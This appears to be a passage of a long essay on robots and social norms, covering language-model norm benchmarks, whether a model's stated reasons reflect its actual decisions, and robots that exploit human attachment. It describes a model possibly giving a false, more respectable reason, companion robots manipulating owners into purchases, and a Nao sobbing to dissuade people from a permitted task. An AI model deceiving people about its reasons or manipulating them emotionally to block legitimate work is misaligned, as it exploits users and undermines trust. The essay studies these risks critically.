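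The method would be hard to use in a real kitchen. The planner needs every probability in advance, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. Four norms give 16 combinations of keeping and suspending at each step, and thirty give more than a billion. Someone also has to supply the weights, although *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) describes algorithms that infer from an agent's behaviour which norms and weights would best explain it.

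Another group, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), does not use weights. In an example from *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, a woman called Karli tells an AI agent not to share her medical records, and later says it may tell her husband about her prescriptions. The later, narrower permission becomes an exception to the ban. If she then bans all sharing again, the new ban cancels the permission. The researchers prove that their rules never make the same act both permitted and forbidden. But in their system, norms can only rule out plans. Even "You must share my health conditions with my children" only allows the agent to share them, so a norm about relieving pain would never prompt the elder-care robot to act.

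### "Can you pass me a mug?"

Nobody would need to write all these norms down if language models had already learned them from text. Scheutz and his colleagues tested whether they had in February 2026. In their example, someone in a communal kitchen asks for a mug when there is one clean mug and two with leftover coffee. The speaker means the clean one if people are serving drinks, but probably means a dirty one if they are clearing up after an event.

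For the test in *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues wrote 120 short scenes, each with five to seven objects and an ambiguous request. They had 210 people each read six scenes and tick the object or objects they thought the speaker meant. The researchers kept the 51 scenes in which the object they expected got the most votes or tied for the most. A program then generated 9,000 scenes from these by varying details such as the objects and the room. In one, Jordan is cooking and asks for "the mug", and Taylor is next to a calculator, a clean mug, two dirty mugs, a pen and a notebook.

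The scenes fall into nine categories of 1,000 scenes each. Seven categories each test a single norm, such as serving with clean items, not serving with decorative ones, or not cleaning something a person is still using. The other two test conflicts, such as whether a hazard takes priority over a dirty item.

Twelve models took the test in three versions. The first gave only the description, the second added a list of logical facts about the scene, and the third also added the norms.

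| | Description | + logical facts | + logical facts and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 60% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 51% | 94% |
| Average of all twelve | 45% | 44% | 71% |

Abrams and colleagues conclude that language models lack a strong grasp of implicit norms but can follow norms that someone gives them. The second conclusion is better supported than the first.

People didn't agree very well on the right answers either. Depending on the norm, only 31% to 65% of their answers picked just the expected object, though 71% to 92% included it. The researchers had already dropped the 69 scenes in which people chose some other object most often. Nobody checked the 9,000 generated scenes with people, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-4.1's 57%. The models also had to answer immediately, whereas a robot in a kitchen could ask which mug the person meant.

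The 99.6% is less impressive than it looks because the researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same norms they used to decide the correct answers. It shows that the model can apply a rule to a described scene, which is useful, but not that people would agree with its choices. The researchers never listed the norms without the logical facts, but those facts made so little difference on average that the high score was probably due mostly to the norms.

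Ten of the twelve models were open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, from 2024 and 2025. So the phrase "even the strongest LLMs" in the paper's abstract doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

### What newer models do

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 550 simulated scenes. Each model received a picture and an ordinary goal, such as reaching a place across the road, but was not told the relevant norm, such as using the crosswalk. The models' plans reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. Compliance improved when the researchers named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and further when they stated the specific rule.

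They also gave Gemini 3 Pro general norms from a large database, but this helped less than a plain description of the relevant objects in the scene. This suggests that the model already had enough norms and mostly failed to detect that one applied, which is the activation problem Malle and colleagues described in 2019.

The newest models are good at following local rules that someone tells them. In one part of Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LUDIUS*, a simulated household robot helps a family celebrate the Korean Lunar New Year and knows the family's rules. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 87% of the episodes and GPT-6 Astra 85%, against 37% for GPT-4o. (Part of that gap has nothing to do with norms, because GPT-4o often wrote a reply without using the command that makes the robot speak.)

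Local norms that nobody states are much harder for models. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a model in a simulated community with a hidden, arbitrary norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape a queue should take. A red X marks anyone who breaks it. After 200 steps of watching and taking part, the model has to finish new tasks without breaking the norm. Claude Opus 5 did this in 55.3% of the test episodes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it reached 90.7%. The best human performance on each norm averaged 88%, which shows that people can solve the task but doesn't measure how well a typical person would do.

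The models learned mainly from being penalised themselves. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of another group. It saw other agents break this imaginary rule 173 times without a penalty, and changed its mind only when its own next move was penalised. Li and colleagues then trained a small model on related norms, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. This is a problem for the last step of Scheutz's plan, in which the robot picks up local norms as it goes. A robot that has to offend people to learn their customs relies on the trial and error that Malle and colleagues wanted to avoid, and real people don't clearly signal every violation.

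So explicit norms help a great deal, as Scheutz has long argued. But the norms in these tests were ordinary sentences in a prompt, with no temporal logic or weights, and that may be enough for many household customs. The argument for a separate formal check is that some errors remain. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about one episode in eleven when told the norm, and nearly all of those failures were violations, since it almost always completed the task. That failure rate may be acceptable for queueing but not for medication.

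### Can a language model give its reasons?

In their 2021 paper on refusals, Briggs and colleagues made another argument for explicit norms. They wrote that learning how to act from people's behaviour isn't enough for a system to justify its decisions, because it can't appeal to principles it never learned or represented.

This is true of a system that only learns which action scores best, but not of everything that learns from behaviour. Kasenberg's algorithm produces a norm as a formula that people can read, and the models in NormGym described the hidden norm in plain words, though their descriptions were often wrong.

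Companies now also train language models on written principles. Anthropic uses a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has trained models to reason through written safety rules before they answer. Such a model has learned principles and can cite them, so the 2021 argument doesn't rule out its justifications. It is harder to establish whether the principle it cites influenced its decision. When the Nao said "But, it is unsafe", the explanation came from the same inference that had stopped it. A language model, however, could choose the clean mug for one reason and then give a different, more respectable reason.

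Scheutz answered in Tufts Now that these models are built to create patterns that seem likely, so "you can never be sure" that the output is true. When he asked ChatGPT about himself, it gave a good summary of his work but included a book he never wrote. He is right that there is no guarantee, but parts of his own robots have none either, including the language model his group tested as a parser for DIARC.

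In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) propose that human behaviour also comes from predictive pattern completion, and that being rational means meeting a culture's standards of justification. If they are right, a reason isn't disqualified just because it was produced by completing likely patterns, but that wouldn't make a language model's reasons reliable.

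A better test is to change the principle and see whether the behaviour changes with it. Kim and colleagues did this with seven models, reversing the family's rules in eleven episodes so that, for instance, children should be served before their elders. The models had passed in 57 cases under the original rules, and they passed in 56 of those under the reversed rules. In those episodes, a model that cited the house rule would have been giving a real reason for what it did. The same check is harder to run on principles a model absorbed in training, because researchers cannot temporarily reverse them.

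## The robot that pleads: attachment, persuasion and deception

If people have become fond of a robot, it can change what they do without giving them a good reason. Scheutz wrote about this in 2009, several years before the Navy project on moral competence. His one-page statement *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* warned that people would form "unidirectional" emotional bonds with robots, meaning attachments that the robots could not return because they have no feelings. He accepted that robots could do a lot of good in elder care and in therapy for autistic children, but wanted the harm discussed at the same time. He later published a chapter under the same title in an MIT Press anthology on robot ethics (Scheutz, 2011).

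### Why people get attached to machines

People constantly read each other's intentions from faces, gestures and posture. In *The Burden of Embodied Autonomy* (2007), Scheutz and Crowell, a psychologist at the University of Notre Dame, where Scheutz then worked, point out that much of this is fast and automatic, so a machine that supplies the right cues can trigger it too. They think robots differ from computers and cars because robots both have bodies and make some decisions for themselves. For example, a humanoid robot that plays football could pick up its prize money and leave, which Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, could not do.

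In 2009, Scheutz thought that people already saw some agency in robots with very little autonomy, such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner and Sony's robot dog Aibo. His reason was that these robots learn a little from experience and choose what to do next.

Scheutz and Crowell also tested how a robot's voice affects people's views of it. In experiments with 35 people, each participant had three minutes to direct a robot to a place from which it could transmit its data. After one minute and again after two, the robot warned that its battery was low. For some participants, its voice also sounded increasingly stressed. Afterward, those participants were more inclined than before to agree that robots should have their own goals and be somewhat autonomous, while the others were not. This was only one of the five survey questions.

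The evidence that people become attached to robots involves very simple machines. Georgia Tech's *Humans Form Emotional Bonds with Robots* (2008) describes a survey of nearly 400 Roomba owners, some of whom named their machines, dressed them in school colours or called them "my baby". Pacific Standard's *The Love Bot*, a magazine article that quotes Scheutz, describes military cases. A US marine in Iraq took the remains of his bomb-disposal robot, Scooby-Doo, to a repair shop. The shop offered him a new robot, but he wanted Scooby-Doo back. At a test site in Arizona, explosions were taking the limbs off an insect-like robot one at a time until a colonel stopped the experiment, calling it "inhumane".

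So attachment doesn't require a face or a human-like body. It is harder to tell from these cases how common or deep the attachment is, since people also name their boats. Rabb, Law and colleagues, who worked in Scheutz's laboratory, later proposed a spectrum from weak to strong attachment, on which the robot's capabilities can affect the strength of the bond. Researchers need something like this because dressing up a robot vacuum cleaner has little in common with mourning a robot that approached bombs so that a person didn't have to.

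### Who could exploit the bond

In Scheutz's main example, a hacker takes over someone's personal robot and makes it recommend products, which the owner buys because of their relationship with the robot. Empathy or guilt would normally stop a human friend from doing this, but the robot most likely can't feel bad about it. A company that sells companion robots could program the same recommendations without a hacker, and its customers would have no break-in to discover.

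In a 2009 statement, Scheutz goes well beyond the risk of an unwanted purchase and suggests that social robots could "possibly completely destroy human societies" by exploiting emotional mechanisms that evolved among creatures who share them. He gives no argument there for how unwanted purchases would lead to the end of society.

His remedy was to require complex robots to have mechanisms for processing affect, as a basis for feelings about themselves and others. A robot that could feel guilt might hesitate to exploit its owner, and the bond would run both ways. But this wouldn't help against the hacker, who could switch off the guilt. A robot that really felt something could also suffer, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine feels anything.

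In Pacific Standard he made the simpler recommendation that designers avoid faces and humanoid forms where possible, since people "can't help falling for these robots". That advice is easy to follow, but the examples of the Roomba and Scooby-Doo, along with experiments from his own laboratory, suggest that it won't be enough.

### The tower of cans

Briggs and Scheutz first published their tower experiment in 2012. *When Robots Object*, by Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, describes the procedure and a later version. Participants believe they are testing how well a robot understands commands. The room contains a yellow, a blue and a red tower of aluminium cans. As the participant arrives, a Nao robot places the last can on the red tower and expresses pride in it. Before the test starts, the robot adds, "Please be careful around my tower." The participant then has to order the robot to knock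 down at least one tower, and is told that more is better.

The robot walks through the yellow and blue towers without complaint. At the first order to knock down the red tower, it objects that it has just built it. At the second, it pleads that it worked really hard on the tower. At the third, it says "Please, no," kneels, puts its head in its hands and sobs. If the participant insists a fourth time, the robot shuffles over with its head down and knocks the tower over. A hidden experimenter controls the robot, which has no moral reasoning or feelings.

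In the original experiment, every participant had the robot knock down the red tower when it didn't protest, but about half left the tower standing when it did. Briggs and Scheutz then found that the protest still worked when a different robot had built the tower, and when the protester was a Create, a wheeled machine related to the Roomba, instead of a Nao.

All these robots spoke, so their voices might have made people hesitate. Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz tested this with 42 Tufts students, not counting 11 sessions discarded because of technical faults. Half of the students heard the Nao speak. The other half read its words on a laptop, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs. Eight of the 21 who heard the robot spared the red tower, as did 11 of the 21 who read its protests, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper concludes that speech probably made people slightly more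 hesitant, even though fewer of the students who heard the robot spared the tower.

In their 2021 paper on refusals, Briggs and colleagues add that nearly everyone who hadn't saved the red tower for last sent the robot to another tower when it protested. Those who returned to the red one usually repeated the order, but roughly a third to a half ended the task before the robot ran out of refusals. Briggs and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that people will at least sometimes listen to a robot that objects to an order.

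But nobody in these experiments was about to do anything wrong. The instructions encouraged participants to knock down the tower of cans, and the robot had no use for it. The robot talked people out of a legitimate task by simulating distress, which makes it more like the hacked robot than like a robot with a conscience. Participants also gave up nothing by sparing the tower, whereas someone who wants money from another person's wallet gives up that money by stopping.

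It isn't clear that people spared the tower out of pity. In the spoken version, six of those who spared it explained why, with four citing the robot's emotional display and two its general reluctance. In the written version, all 11 gave a reason, and ten cited reluctance. Some may have been respecting the robot's apparent wishes, while others may have thought the command wasn't working.

### Where a signal becomes a deception

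A display that could stop someone from doing wrong could also manipulate someone who is doing nothing wrong. Scheutz had raised this problem five years before the tower experiment. He and Crowell grant that the robot with the stressed voice was "stressed" in a thin sense, because its goals had become urgent, but they say it didn't experience stress as humans do and wasn't aware of being in that state. They call such displays "to some extent deceptive" and ask whether robots should use them to advance their goals, but they don't answer. They also expect that if people turn out to believe robots more readily than they believe humans, someone will use robots to sell things.

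Their example suggests one possible standard, though they don't propose it. A voice that sounds urgent when time is running out gives the listener true information, even if it also implies a feeling the robot doesn't have. Sobbing over a tower of cans gives no true information. By this standard, the elder-care robot could sound alarmed when its patient stops breathing, but it couldn't cry to make the patient take a pill.

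The standard is too weak by itself, because a sales robot that sounded eager would also be expressing a real goal, to sell. It matters whose goal the display serves and whether the person would still go along with it after learning how it works.

Scheutz's work on moral competence makes any such line harder to maintain. If a moral robot has to express concern, as he and Malle thought it might, a robot that feels nothing can only imitate that concern. A plain refusal with a reason, like the Nao's at the table edge, avoids this problem. It might work about as well as sobbing, since people who read the written protests mostly cited the robot's reluctance. But that robot also knelt, hid its face and told people how hard it had worked. Comparing the sobbing Nao with one that only explained its objection would be a much better test.

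### The case for being fond of a robot

By 2022 Scheutz's laboratory was discussing the benefits of attachment at greater length. In *Examining attachment to robots*, Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2022), including Scheutz, suggest that attachment might make interaction more natural and the robot more effective, and might give people company and improve their well-being. In the mildest harmful case they consider, a person makes poor use of the robot. In more severe cases, the robot deceives people or influences them without their noticing. They recommend rethinking people's relationships with social robots to keep the benefits of attachment while minimizing the harm.

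Rethinking is unlikely to help if people's reactions to robots are as automatic as Scheutz thinks. Someone can know that the Nao feels nothing and still not want to make it cry. But the reactions depend partly on what people see. Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, cite a study in which children were more likely to rate an expressive robot as "like a machine" if they saw the operator press a button on its chest than if the operator used a remote control. In the tower experiments, the operator was out of sight. Letting people see how a robot works may weaken these reactions more than telling them that it has no feelings.

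Prescott and Robillard mainly argue that a relationship doesn't have to be mutual or equal to be worth having. People admire celebrities who have never heard of them and look after relatives who can't do the same in return. People treat the loyalty of pets as a model of friendship, although a pet and its owner aren't equals. If these relationships have value, one with a robot could too, and some studies have found that robot companions ease loneliness.

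The comparison with pets offers limited reassurance, because a dog does feel something for its owner, and no company can change the dog's behaviour overnight. Prescott and Robillard accept that the ethical risk is higher when a relationship with a robot is intense, emotional or unequal in the robot's favour. Scheutz's hacked companion would fit that description, so although they answer the complaint that one-sided bonds are worthless, his worry about exploitation remains.

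Some philosophers also doubt that an owner who is attached to a robot must be deceived about it. A reader can grieve for a character in a novel without believing that the character exists, and a robot's owner might play along in the same way. The parallel is imperfect, because a novel ends, whereas the robot stays in the home and responds to its owner. The argument still seems fair for a healthy adult who knows what the machine is, but it doesn't cover the nursing-home residents described in Pacific Standard who seemed to believe that Paro, a robot seal, was a real animal. And an owner who is only playing along may still buy what the robot recommends.

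The practical argument for robot companions is that there aren't enough human carers. Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, makes this argument in the same article. The article also cites a 2009 review of 43 studies, which found that social robots improved older people's mood and eased their stress. Sherry Turkle of MIT replies that people near the end of their lives deserve to talk to someone who knows what it is to fear death. She is probably right about what they deserve, but some of them may have no company without a robot.

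### Expressive robots in 2026

Researchers are now studying how to produce the reactions that worry Scheutz. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes a University of Glasgow study in which 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that added different faces and voices to a Qoobo, a cushion with a swinging tail. The volunteers ranked the combinations by how clearly they expressed emotion, how much empathy they aroused and how appropriate they seemed. Animal-like and anime-style faces ranked highest, and faces did more than sounds to create a connection.

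The volunteers said that reading the robot's emotions correctly was very important to them, but how easy the emotions were to read had little influence on which designs they preferred. People may therefore not know what draws them to a robot, which supports the laboratory's concern about subconscious influence. But the study gives little support to Scheutz's advice about humanoid forms. A cushion with a cartoon face appealed to people, and they liked human sounds less than animal ones, even though the human sounds were easier to interpret. The study measured first impressions, so it can't show whether people would become attached to the cushion over time.

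An expressive robot can also make people wary. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with the humanoid robot Pepper. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some participants, and stayed motionless with others. It sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions.

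Errors reduced the robot's influence and people's trust in it, whether or not it was expressive. When the expressive robot made errors, participants' levels of oxytocin, a hormone known for its role in social bonding, rose. Participants with higher levels during these errors trusted the robot less and took its advice less often. Ayaz and colleagues conclude that the rise in oxytocin reflected suspicion rather than affection.

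This counts against the idea that people can't resist a friendly machine's influence. But the experiment tested conversations, not a bond formed over months at home. Pepper also made noticeable mistakes, whereas a robot built to exploit its owner would be polite and give mostly good advice.
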